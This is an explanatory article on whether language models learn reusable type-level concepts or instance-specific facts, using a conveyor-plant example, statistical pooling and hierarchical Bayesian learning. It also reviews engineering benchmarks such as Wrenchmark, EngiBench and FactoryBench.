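# Do language models form reusable type-level concepts or instance-specific ones, and why it matters for generalisation

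## What separates a type-level concept from an instance-level one?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text is about particular things, such as one factory, one patient or one court case. From it, a model can learn instance-level concepts, which are tied to one particular thing, or type-level concepts, which are about a kind of thing and also apply to members of that kind that did not appear in its training text. How far language models form type-level concepts directly affects how well they handle cases outside their training data.

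Suppose a small plant has four conveyors, C1 to C4, and one robot, R1, which lifts cartons off C2 and sets them down on C3. A model trains on two years of the plant's maintenance records. In those records, C3 runs at half a metre per second and one of its bearings overheats in summer. When cartons jammed at the far end of C3, R1 had nowhere to put the next one and stopped. When C1 jammed, the packing table that feeds it stopped too.

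An instance-level learner knows facts about particular named things. It can give C3's speed and predict that R1 will stop the next time C3 jams. A type-level learner knows those facts too, but it also knows that conveyors in general move items along a fixed path in a fixed order, so a jam at the far end backs up to whatever feeds the conveyor. Suppose a second plant installs a conveyor, C5, fed by a labelling machine, and nobody has ever written about C5 jamming. The type-level learner can still predict that a jam will stop the labelling machine, but the instance-level learner can't, because it has learned only about particular conveyors and C5 isn't one of them.

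The type-level learner must also leave out facts that were only about C3. It does not predict that C5 runs at half a metre per second or that its bearing overheats. A learner that expected C5's bearing to overheat would also be applying what it learned to a new case, but it would be over-generalising.

The wording comes from engineering. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) saw little point in a model learning about one special machine, since engineers often supply those details as input. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) use "concept" more strictly in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, to mean a compact, reusable piece of knowledge that limits what counts as a valid instance. This rules out one-off facts and named entities, so what a model has learned about C3 alone would hardly count as a concept.

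### Older forms of the distinction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished types from tokens in 1906 by counting words. He observed that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the", although English has only one word "the". He called the word a type and each occurrence a token. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of three Honda Civics, which are three token cars but one type of car.

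In Peirce's sense, a type is a repeatable pattern and its tokens are its occurrences. "Conveyor" and C3 are related as kind and member, which is close to Peirce's distinction but not obviously the same. Liebesman notes that philosophers often use the terms interchangeably and considers kind and member the most plausible match among the neighbouring distinctions, but leaves the question open. Miller, in a separate encyclopedia entry also titled *Types and Tokens*, discusses a possible difference, which is that types may share the properties of their tokens while kinds need not. For example, one hippo may be 14 feet long, but the species has no such length. Miller then shows that this difference breaks down for words, since "color" and "colour" are tokens of one word but are spelled differently.

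The word "conveyor" may occur a thousand times in a manual, and a language model could learn where the word goes and which words tend to follow it while learning very little about the machines.

A type is also more than a list of its members. Liebesman sets out the traditional view that a set has its members necessarily, so adding conveyor C5 to the set of conveyors C1 to C4 makes a different set. The type "conveyor" stays the same when C5 is added. A model that had only memorised the list would have no basis for classifying C5 as a conveyor.

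Programmers make a similar distinction between a class and its instances. A class is a written description that many objects share. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) gives the example of a class "Dog" that groups the concepts of breed and age. A class "Conveyor" might have empty slots for speed and length, plus a rule for what happens in a jam. To create the instance C3, a programmer fills in the slots.

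IDTA's *Specification of the Asset Administration Shell* (2026), an industrial standard for describing equipment digitally, adopts international definitions under which an instance is a "concrete, clearly identifiable component of a certain type". A "type asset" is the abstract representation of a set of machines with common features. That set may be empty, so a manufacturer can describe a model of conveyor before building one. The distinction also applies to properties, since a shared dictionary defines a property such as belt speed and the manufacturer supplies its value.

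In software and in industry, a person writes the type down. If a language model has a conveyor type, it came from training and is stored without a label somewhere among billions of numbers. Finding out whether it is there takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### The working parts of a language model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The term has drifted from Peirce's use, which is a good reason to call C3 an instance and not a token.) The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write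 the update that a layer makes to a token's vector as a plain sum:

*new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP*

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, depend on the text it is processing, whereas the weights, which fix how each layer computes, stay the same for every text. Because each head adds its output to the sum separately, researchers can examine or replace a single head's output and see what changes.

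A language model can learn through changes to its weights or from examples in its prompt. In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a plant's maintenance records. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts examples in the prompt, such as a few film reviews each labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model continues the pattern for a new review. The model loses anything it learned this way once the examples are no longer in the prompt.

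### Three abilities that look alike

Suppose someone asks a model what a jammed conveyor does to the machine that feeds it, and the model answers correctly. The model has used a type it learned in pre-training, from text in which people had already worked out what conveyors do. This ability is useful, but it involves no new instance and no new type.

Recognising a new instance as a member of a known type requires more. The second plant's manual might never use the word "conveyor" and instead describe "unit 5", a moving belt that takes cartons from the labelling machine to a lift. The model has to identify unit 5 as a conveyor before it can apply what it has learned about conveyors. Some tests make this easier by supplying the category. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes one such test, COMPS, which checks whether a new concept inherits the right property and whether unrelated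 concepts interfere. For instance, if a user introduces a made-up animal as a kind of bird, the model should predict that it has feathers.

Forming a new type from instances is a different task again, because no category exists yet. Suppose the plant also has three unusual stations, D1 to D3, that each hold cartons until a full row is waiting and then release the whole row at once. If no text in the training data describes such a machine, the model has to find what the three have in common and apply it to D4. Children do something like this early. Parab's survey cites experiments in which children who learn that dogs bark come to expect that animals of any one kind all make the same sound, and other work suggests that nine-month-old infants can generalise in this way from very few examples.

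Some evidence suggests that recognising and learning could be separate processes inside a single model. Yang and colleagues studied prompts with worked examples and found that some attention heads mainly narrow the output to the labels in use, while largely different heads steer it towards the correct label for the particular input. They call these functions task recognition and task learning. The parallel is loose, because identifying "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers is much simpler than recognising a conveyor.

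A model that can define "conveyor" has shown only that it can use a type from training. Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually pick one out of a pile of poems, so a person's good definition is decent evidence that they can apply the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways, and that it fails for models if their misunderstandings differ from ours. They had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when models judged whether examples fitted the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. They also failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing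 or editing an example of those concepts.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Mancoridis and Hitzig later tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by having each one produce something that depends on a concept and then judge its own output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had produced a single valid example, 0.67 for a deliberately invalid one and 0.60 for a list of true examples. The newer models therefore sometimes apply a concept differently when they produce an instance than when they judge one. Self-consistency also does not guarantee correctness, since in a set of medical cases the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

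### Four signs of a type-level concept

If a definition is weak evidence of a type-level concept, other evidence is needed. Researchers have looked for four signs: the model applies the concept to held-out instances, extends its properties to all members except the exceptions, keeps the same internal representation of it when the wording changes, and can use it in new combinations. A model can show one of these signs without the others.

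The most direct sign of a type-level concept is that it carries over to held-out instances, which are members of the type that researchers keep out of the training data or the prompt, as C5 was. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually clean test of this with nonsense words. They arranged eight invented entities in a tree, so that entities on the same branch shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the continued pre-training of existing models. One extra property, "chubbles bragely", occurred in training only with an entity named "bisder". The researchers then tested whether the model would extend it to bisder's closest relative, "ruper". They compared the probability of "ruper chubbles bragely" with the probability of ruper having properties taught only for entities on other branches, because repeating any nonsense phrase in training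 could make it more likely after every name. The model gave the sibling's property a higher probability, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties that had made bisder and ruper siblings.

A model can get one held-out instance right by luck, or by using a rule that happens to fit that case. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests reasoning models on puzzles built around concepts such as "above and below", with ten test questions for each underlying rule. The best model in the comparison, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one question right on 93.21% of the tasks but all ten right on only 23.17%. If it had answered each question independently at its overall accuracy of 63.48%, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of tasks. Its correct answers therefore cluster in certain tasks, which suggests that it applies some rules reliably and others poorly.

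Inheritance with exceptions means that an instance takes on the properties of its type except those that don't apply to it. Conveyors move items along a path, and most have a motor, but a sloping gravity roller conveyor does not. If C5 is a gravity conveyor, a model should drop the motor and keep the path. People make a related distinction between what is true of a thing because of its kind and what is merely common. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, asked people to rate statements from −3 (false) to +3 (true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and 2.6 when the wording became "because they are airplanes". The same change lowered the rating for airplanes having passengers from 1.8 to 0.6.

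When Hu and colleagues controlled for how common each property was, GPT-4's ratings still separated the two sorts of property. GPT-3.5's ratings barely did, and the separation largely vanished in six smaller models. Some of the gap may come from the method, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave ratings directly, whereas for the smaller models the researchers measured how similar the vectors for the thing and the property were.

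The third sign is invariance inside the model. If the model has one concept behind "conveyor", "moving belt" and the German "Förderband", all three should produce much the same internal representation. Right answers to all three wordings are not enough to show this, because the model could reach them through separate mechanisms, so researchers compare activations. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) does this for relations such as "opposite of" across languages and question formats.

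New combinations test whether a model can use a concept separately from the setting in which it learned it. Parab's example is a cow with pink zebra stripes, which anyone with separate concepts of a cow, the colour pink and a zebra can imagine. In the second plant, the equivalent might be a layout in which C5 feeds two robots that take turns. If one robot stops, C5 might back up, or the other robot might keep it clear. The first plant's records do not show which would happen, because R1 worked alone and every jam there had a single cause. A model can work it out only if it has separate concepts of conveyors and robots that it can combine in an arrangement it has not seen before.

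## Why would a type-level concept help a model generalise, and when would it mislead?

A type-level concept helps a learner use evidence about one instance to predict others of the same type. Suppose a company runs 200 conveyors of four types and wants to know five properties of each, such as how fast it runs and how often it jams. An instance-level learner has to estimate 1,000 numbers, five for each conveyor, using only that conveyor's records. A type-level learner estimates 20 numbers, five for each type, using records from about 50 conveyors per type. It then adds a small deviation for each conveyor, which stays near zero unless that conveyor's records clearly differ from what is typical for its type.

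### Borrowing evidence from other instances

Statisticians call this pooling, and its benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose conveyors of one type take 10 seconds on average to carry a carton from end to end. The true times of individual units vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 second. Stopwatch measurements vary around a unit's true time with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A technician times a new unit once and gets 14 seconds.

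An instance-level learner has only that measurement, so it estimates 14 seconds. A type-level learner combines the measurement with the type's average, using a formula that Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, gives for this kind of problem:

*estimate = M + B × (x − M), where B = A / (A + σ²)*

Here *M* is the type's average, *x* is the measurement, *A* is the variance between units, and *σ²* is the variance of a measurement. A variance is the square of a spread. With *A* = 1 and *σ²* = 4, *B* is 1/5, so the estimate is 10 + (1/5)(4) = 10.8 seconds. The learner treats most of the extra 4 seconds as measurement error because measurements vary more than conveyors do.

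Over many such units, the instance-only estimate has an expected squared error of 4. Pooling removes a fraction 1 − *B* of that error, leaving 0.8. The table shows that this benefit shrinks as the learner takes more measurements of the new unit. Its last column gives the error when the learner has assigned the unit to the wrong type and the true time is 14 seconds.

| Measurements of the new unit | Pooled estimate if they average 14 s | Squared error, instance only | Squared error, right type | Squared error, wrong type |
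|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 s | no estimate | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 10.8 s | 4 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 12 s | 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| 16 | 13.2 s | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first row is the case of a held-out instance that nobody has measured, where only the type-level learner can make an estimate.

The example assumes the learner already knows the type's average and spread, but it can estimate both from the instances. Efron illustrates this with 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. Moving every player's batting average towards the group's average of 0.265 cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season by more than two-thirds. Willard James and Charles Stein had proved that, with four or more quantities, a pooled estimate of this kind always has a lower expected total error than separate estimates. If the group's members differ widely, the estimate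 of *A* is large, *B* is close to 1 and the method hardly pools.

### The cost of a wrong type

Now suppose the new unit looks like the other conveyors but is a slower kind of machine, with a true transit time of 14 seconds. The pooled estimate will average 10.8 seconds, which is 3.2 seconds too low. Squaring that gives 10.24, and the remaining measurement error adds 0.16, for a total squared error of 10.4. The instance-only error is still 4, so using the wrong type gives an error 2.6 times as large as using no type.

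A learner can still benefit from pooling when it is uncertain of the type. If a unit belongs to the slower kind with probability *p*, the expected error from pooling is 0.8(1 − *p*) + 10.4*p*, which is below 4 when *p* is under one-third. With these numbers, a learner that picks the wrong type a quarter of the time still gains on average. However, the errors are large for the misclassified units, and a factory may care more about a large error on one machine than about the average error.

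Pooling can make the estimate worse even for a unit that does belong to the type. Here, it gives a worse expected result for any unit whose true time is more than about 2.4 seconds from the average, which is roughly one unit in 70. Efron calls this the Clemente problem, after Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the group. Clemente's early average was 0.400, the pooled estimate was 0.294, and his average for the rest of the season was 0.346, so the pooled estimate was about as much too low as the early average was too high. In *Rejoinder* (2010), a reply to commentators, Efron imagined that the figures were cure rates for 18 experimental drugs, in which case lowering the best drug's estimate from 0.400 to 0.294 would seem much less attractive.

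James and Stein's theorem concerns the total error across a group, not the error in each case, and it does not show which cases belong together. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) points out that pooling assumes the samples are relevant to one another, and describes this assumption as questionable in most practical problems. A language model can make the equivalent mistake by over-generalising, for example by predicting that a gravity conveyor has a motor.

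### Learning types and instances together

A learner also has to work out which properties the instances of a type share. Conveyors of one type may all use the same mechanism but run at quite different speeds. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) shows how a learner could discover this from the same data it uses to learn about the instances.

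In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. Normally, one marble would be little evidence about the rest, but they can reasonably conclude that all the marbles in it are black because each earlier bag was uniform in colour. "Bags in this stack are uniform in colour" is an overhypothesis, meaning abstract knowledge that narrows the more specific hypotheses worth considering.

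A bag corresponds to a type, a marble to an instance and colour to a property. Stations D1 to D3, for example, are the unusual machines that hold cartons until a row is full. A learner that has seen many types of machine may have learned that members of a type nearly always share a mechanism but not a speed. After seeing only D1, it could expect D2 to release cartons a row at a time too, but it would not expect D2 to run at the same speed.

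The model of Kemp and colleagues has three levels. The first is the mix of colours in each bag. The second consists of two quantities that describe the stack: *β*, the average mix of colours across all the bags, and *α*, which is small when each bag is nearly uniform and large when each bag resembles the stack as a whole. The third level is a set of initial assumptions about *α* and *β*, which the researchers fixed in advance. The model infers the first two levels together from the marbles it has seen. If *α* and *β* were known, its estimate of the share of black marbles in a bag after *n* draws would be:

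*estimate = β + [n / (n + α)] × (observed share − β)*

This is the conveyor formula again, where a smaller *α* gives new evidence more weight. If half the marbles in the stack are black and *α* is 0.1, drawing one black marble raises the estimated share of black marbles in its bag from 50% to about 95%. If a quarter are black and *α* is 10, the estimate rises from 25% to about 32%.

Kemp and colleagues gave the model ten bags of black marbles and ten of white. After one black marble was drawn from a new bag, the model predicted that 99% of that bag was black, so one draw was almost as informative as 20. A comparison model with *α* and *β* fixed predicted 75%. It made the same prediction after 20 bags of mixed colours, because it could not learn what bags were like in general.

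The model also predicts which data are best for learning an overhypothesis. Given 64 draws from uniform bags, a learner can infer the most about bags in general from two draws from each of 32 bags. Taking 32 draws from each of two bags gives a lot of information about those two but little about bags in general, and taking one draw from each of 64 bags gives none about whether bags are uniform. For machines, this means a learner should learn more about types in general from two examples of each of many types than from a long history of two types. A learner can even acquire the abstract knowledge first. After pairs of draws from 32 bags, 22 of them mixed, the model's estimate of how varied bags are in general was fairly certain, while its estimates for particular bags were still uncertain.

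Children seem to learn something similar. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues describe, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning four invented names, each for two objects of the same shape. Afterwards, they extended a new object's name to another object of the same shape 70% of the time, which children of that age do not normally do. The model reproduced this pattern, but it also predicted that the training would work without names as long as the children knew which objects belonged together. In the experiment, children who heard no names did not generalise to new categories. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realised that each pair formed a category.

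An extended version of the model addresses the problem of wrong types by inferring the groups from the data. It isn't given the number of kinds, but it starts with a bias towards few. Given two examples of each of two solid objects and two substances, it inferred that there were two kinds, and that shape mattered for one and material for the other. A learner like this would not have to treat the 14-second conveyor as a member of the 10-second type. If it had learned a second, equally common type that averaged 14 seconds with the same spread, one measurement of 14 seconds would favour the second type by about five to one.

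Kemp and colleagues describe what an ideal learner would conclude, but do not propose a mechanism. They acknowledge that the top level must come from somewhere. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to produce the same result, and a language model can memorise individual instances without pooling them.

*Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (Wu, Dayan and colleagues, 2024) offers one mechanism for sequences such as text, a program that groups items into a single variable when they occur between the same neighbours. The program transferred these variables to new sequences in a more human-like way than the language models of the time did. The method could also produce a wrong type. If maintenance records mention both lifts and conveyors between a labelling machine and a robot, the program might group lifts with conveyors, even though the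 two fail in different ways.

### A formal test of a shared concept

Even if a model has grouped its instances sensibly, its concept of a conveyor might not match an engineer's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two learners that make the same predictions can be sure that their concepts correspond. A latent is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *Λ* natural over two sets of observations, *X₁* and *X₂*, if it meets two conditions:

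- **Mediation:** *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)*. Given the latent, neither set provides any more information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** *H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε* and *H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε*. Either set alone is enough to recover the latent, with at most a small remaining uncertainty *ε*, measured in bits.

An earlier and less formal post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, applies the conditions to dogs. A single dog is not enough to recover the general properties of dogs, since it might have three legs, so the post compares large random groups. The same approach works for 1,000 conveyors of the type in the worked example. If a technician times each one once, either half of them gives the type's average to within about 0.1 seconds, while a single timing is typically off by more than 2 seconds. Once the type's general properties are known, the first 500 conveyors should provide almost no further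 information about the second 500.

Sometimes no natural latent exists. Three flips of a biased coin are independent given the bias, but one flip is far too little to recover the bias. The independence condition can also fail. If two conveyors of the same type stand in the same hot hall, an overheated bearing in one makes an overheated bearing in the other more likely, even when everything about the type is known.

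Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one learner's latent is natural, a second learner can compute it from any latent of its own that meets the mediation condition. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second learner might use *X₁* itself as its latent, which meets the mediation condition because nothing in *X₁* remains unexplained once *X₁* is known. The first learner's latent must then be recoverable from *X₁* alone, and by the same argument from *X₂* alone, which is the redundancy condition. If "conveyor" is natural in this sense, an engineer's concept and a model's should be translatable into each other.

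The guarantee requires the two learners to make the same predictions, and close agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two observers of a million-bit channel. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is noise, but each gives the other's view a tiny probability. About 50 bits of evidence would move either observer to the other's view, yet the first has a natural latent of a million bits and the second has an empty one.

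The conditions also don't determine which type to use. Adragna observes that a collection of dogs contains a huge number of natural latents, including one for grey dogs with three legs. A plant's records might likewise support "conveyor", "conveyor in a hot hall" and "conveyor that someone installed on a Tuesday". The choice between them depends on what the concept is for, which the conditions don't specify. A reader of the earlier post objected that a good definition should start from what the information lets someone do. In the reader's example, a gear is useful because pushing on one part turns the whole thing. This property is related to, but different from, being able to predict the whole gear from one part.

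### Reusing results and replacing components

In engineering, the goals are usually clear. Heesch and colleagues say type-level concepts let engineers reuse results from one system in another and look for improvements, such as replacing conveyors with autonomous vehicles.

Engineers already reuse results in this way with explicit statistical models. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) describes models that give each machine its own parameters but favour similar values across the group, and cites earlier uses on a truck fleet and a wind farm. *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023) concentrates on group members with far less data than the rest, where the gain in the worked example was also largest. *Multitask learning for improved scour detection* (Brealy, 2024) treats an offshore wind farm as a population of nominally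 identical turbines. Harmless differences between the turbines, such as seabed conditions, can hide real damage. Estimating foundation stiffness jointly for the population and each turbine made anomaly detection more robust than treating every turbine separately.

In these cases, engineers choose the population. A language model that processes records from two plants has to infer whether their conveyors belong to the same population. A theorem in *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent stays natural when the proportions of data from two sources change, it is approximately natural for each source separately. This suggests checking whether a conveyor type stays natural as the mix of the two plants' records changes. A type that is natural at only one mix may not describe either plant well.

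Someone who knows that a conveyor moves items between two fixed points can ask what else would do that job, and might consider a vehicle. They can also work out what else the replacement would change. For example, vehicles can take different routes, so a blockage may no longer stop the machine that feeds them. Pooled measurements aren't enough for this kind of redesign, and someone who knows only facts about conveyor C3 is limited to changes such as adjusting its speed or replacing its bearings.

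The choice of type matters here too. Suppose conveyor C5 takes 14 seconds to carry cartons to the robots because the glue on their labels needs that long to dry. Most conveyors only move things, so a planner who treats C5 as typical might replace it with a vehicle that makes the trip in five seconds. The cartons would then arrive with the glue still wet.

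## What did the engineering test with robots and conveyors find?

In May 2025, Heesch and colleagues asked four language models about types such as robots and conveyors in the setting of two production plants: a glass foaming plant and a simulated plant with seven stages. Their public collection, Wrenchmark, has more than 100 questions, including 45 about world models, roughly a model's picture of what a plant contains and how it works. These 45 questions fall into four categories, one of which is about type-level concepts.

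OpenAI's GPT-4o ran in the cloud. The other three models were smaller and ran on local computers: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one). Each answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers asked each model every question more than once and counted only its worst answer to each.

The paper doesn't include any of its type-level questions, so the one here is made up. For the small plant with robot R1 and conveyors C1 to C4, a type-level question might be "What must a machine be able to do to replace any of the conveyors?" An instance-level question would be "Which conveyor does R1 lift cartons from?"

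### Lower scores, but not for every model

On the type-level questions, Qwen2.5 scored 0.40, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 0.55, Llama 3.3 0.70 and GPT-4o 0.85. Their average was 0.625, compared with averages between 0.74 and 0.80 in the other three world-model categories. Llama 3.3, however, did worse in one of those categories than on the type-level questions.

Heesch and colleagues concluded that the models "failed to abstract". That fits Qwen2.5, which got less than half the marks, but not GPT-4o, whose type-level score is higher than the four-model average in any of the other three categories. The choice of model made more difference than whether the question was about a type. The best and worst models were 0.45 apart on type-level questions, while the type-level average was at most 0.175 below the average for any other category.

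The type-level result also looks less unusual beside the paper's other question sets, which cover a plant's structure, the intentions behind its design and the diagnosis of faults. Seven of their 14 categories had lower averages than the type-level questions. The table compares a few of these categories.

| Category | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
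| Effects of replacing a subsystem | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Type-level concepts | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Causes of a fault or change | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Several variables that affect one another | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Building physical models | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Spotting absurd designs | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

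The questions in the first row draw on type-level knowledge because they involve predicting the effects of a replacement, such as using vehicles instead of conveyors. The models did fairly well, but there were only four such questions.

The type-level category is small too. All four type-level scores are multiples of 0.05, which fits a set of ten questions marked in halves. In that case, GPT-4o lost one and a half marks and Qwen2.5 lost six. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is:

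*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

For *p* = 0.625 and *n* = 10, the standard error is 0.15. Averaging over four models reduces it to about 0.08 at best, and less if the models tend to fail the same questions. The other categories have similar errors, so the difference between two categories has a standard error of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Heesch and colleagues found gaps of 0.115 to 0.175. Half marks would make the errors somewhat smaller, but a different ten questions could plausibly have eliminated the gaps.

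### Counting only the worst answer

The scores are hard to interpret because each one records the worst of several answers, so it depends on reliability as well as ability. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time would get credit only 73% of the time (0.9³) if the worst of three independent answers counted.

On the same assumptions, GPT-4o's score of 0.85 would mean about 95% of its individual answers were right, and Qwen2.5's 0.40 would mean about 74%. The type-level average would correspond to 86%, compared with 90% to 93% for the other three categories. Repeated answers from one model tend to resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller. Still, a model that answers correctly three times out of four has some grasp of the concept, though not a reliable one.

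Scoring this way makes practical sense because a maintenance engineer may ask a question once and act on the answer, so a model that is sometimes badly wrong is a risk even if it is usually right. But repeating one question only tests whether the answer is stable. Asking about many different members of a type, and checking how often the model gets all of them right, would be a better test of whether it has a type-level concept. *ConceptARC at Scale* did something similar with its puzzles by counting how often a model got every test question in a task right.

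### From wrong answers to missing concepts

The type-level questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to types. Matched pairs of questions would help rule this out. A pair could have one question about what happens to the machine feeding C3 when C3 jams, and another about what happens to a machine feeding any conveyor when that conveyor jams. If a model often got the first right and the second wrong, the difficulty of the engineering would not explain the difference.

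Heesch and colleagues made one such comparison in a separate forecasting part of the study. They gave the models measurements from a simulated system of three connected tanks and asked them to predict the next values. Some prompts described the system correctly, and others described the wrong system. If a model was using knowledge of tanks, its forecasts should have been less accurate with the wrong description.

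Qwen2.5's mean squared error was 0.0116 with either a short correct description or a wrong one. GPT-4o's error was slightly lower with the wrong description, at 0.73 compared with 0.81. Llama 3.3's error rose from 0.032 to 0.060 with the wrong description, but it rose further, to 0.079, with a longer correct one. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly continuing repeating patterns in the numbers. These results are better evidence that a model ignores the type than a low score on ten questions would be, although they come from a task on which language models generally did poorly. A specialised model with about 5,000 parameters had an error of 0.010, lower than any of the four language models.

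The paper also connects the failure to abstract with the models' "latent layers", the internal layers between input and answer. Wrong answers can't establish this connection, because a model might represent a concept internally but fail to use it in its answer. A model might also answer correctly without the concept, by repeating a memorised phrase.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark built on sensor recordings from robot arms, shows how poorly a model's answers can reflect the information inside it. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether each recording contained a fault. It answered yes every time and was right in 37% of cases. A linear probe, a simple classifier they trained to detect faults from the model's activations, was right in 83%.

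That doesn't show that the model had a concept of a fault it couldn't report, because a probe on a network with the same design and random, untrained weights was right 84% of the time. The information was already easy to extract from the sensor readings, so training had not added anything that the probe could detect. When the probe classified faults into six kinds, it averaged 45% on both the trained and the untrained network. Testing a claim about latent layers therefore requires examining the model's internals and running a control like this one, but Heesch and colleagues relied only on the model's answers.

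### The advice to stay with instances

Heesch and colleagues advise engineers to avoid tasks that need type-level abstractions. In their words, "The closer the task is to a concrete, instance-level problem, the better."

The advice was sensible for the smaller models tested. Qwen2.5 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 lost about half the marks on type-level questions, and a company that wants to keep its data on its own computers might well have chosen one of them. The evidence is much weaker for language models in general, since the strongest of the four scored 0.85. The paper partly allows for this by describing large models as much more dependable than small ones and treating the advice as most important for agents working without supervision. It also calls for regular re-evaluation as new models appear.

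Following the advice has a drawback too, since engineers give up the chance to reuse results. It would often be better for a model to suggest what conveyors have in common and for an engineer to check the suggestion. This is close to the supervised use that Heesch and colleagues recommend.

### Newer engineering benchmarks

Several larger benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test a good deal of engineering knowledge, but they don't compare type-level questions with matched instance-level ones.

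Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, come closest to using matched questions. They sorted engineering problems into three levels, which range from applying a single formula to open-ended design. For each problem in the first two levels, they wrote three variants:

- **Reworded:** the wording, the numbers or both change, but the method of solution stays the same.
- **Knowledge added:** the problem comes with the relevant formulas and constants. For example, a question about the voltage across a resistor also states Ohm's law.
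- **Abstracted:** the engineering disappears and only the mathematics is left.

The reworded problems are a little like held-out instances, because a model that has learned a kind of problem should also solve a new version of it. On the single-step problems, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.9% to 81.5%. On the multi-step problems, accuracy fell much more for some small models. It fell by 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 1.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models tested. Zhou and colleagues take the large drops as a sign that many models rely on superficial patterns. That may be right, but when they prompted a model to generate the variants, they also asked for the answer to be "as difficult as possible", so some of the reworded problems may simply be harder.

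Despite its name, the abstracted variant does little to test type-level concepts. In one example, a platform 2 metres wide sinks 0.01 metres into water under a load of 60 kilograms, and the model has to estimate its length. The abstracted version asks for the value of 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1000). Whoever wrote it has already recognised a problem about floating objects and chosen the right principle, so the model only has to do the arithmetic.

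Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6% when the problem supplied the relevant knowledge and another 15.5% when the problem was purely mathematical. Much of the model's difficulty therefore came before the calculation, in knowing the principle or seeing that it applied. Seeing that a principle applies is similar to recognising a new instance of a known type, but neither variant tests whether a model can form a new type.

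*FactoryBench* has 69,691 questions about recordings from robot arms. Researchers deliberately caused faults, such as collisions or missing screws, during some of the recordings. In one kind of question, the language model must identify which of three robots produced a recording. This tests recognition of types, since each robot model is a type, but the answer options name the types in advance. The benchmark keeps 15% of its questions private, grouped by recording, so the private questions are about new recordings from the same machines. They don't show whether a language model's ability with one robot carries over to another.

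The six models did poorly even with these familiar machines. A human expert answered a sample of the questions. On those about what a robot was doing, the expert scored 0.96 and the best model scored 0.71. On those about the effects of an event such as a collision, the scores were 0.98 and 0.66. The six models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developers have since released newer versions.

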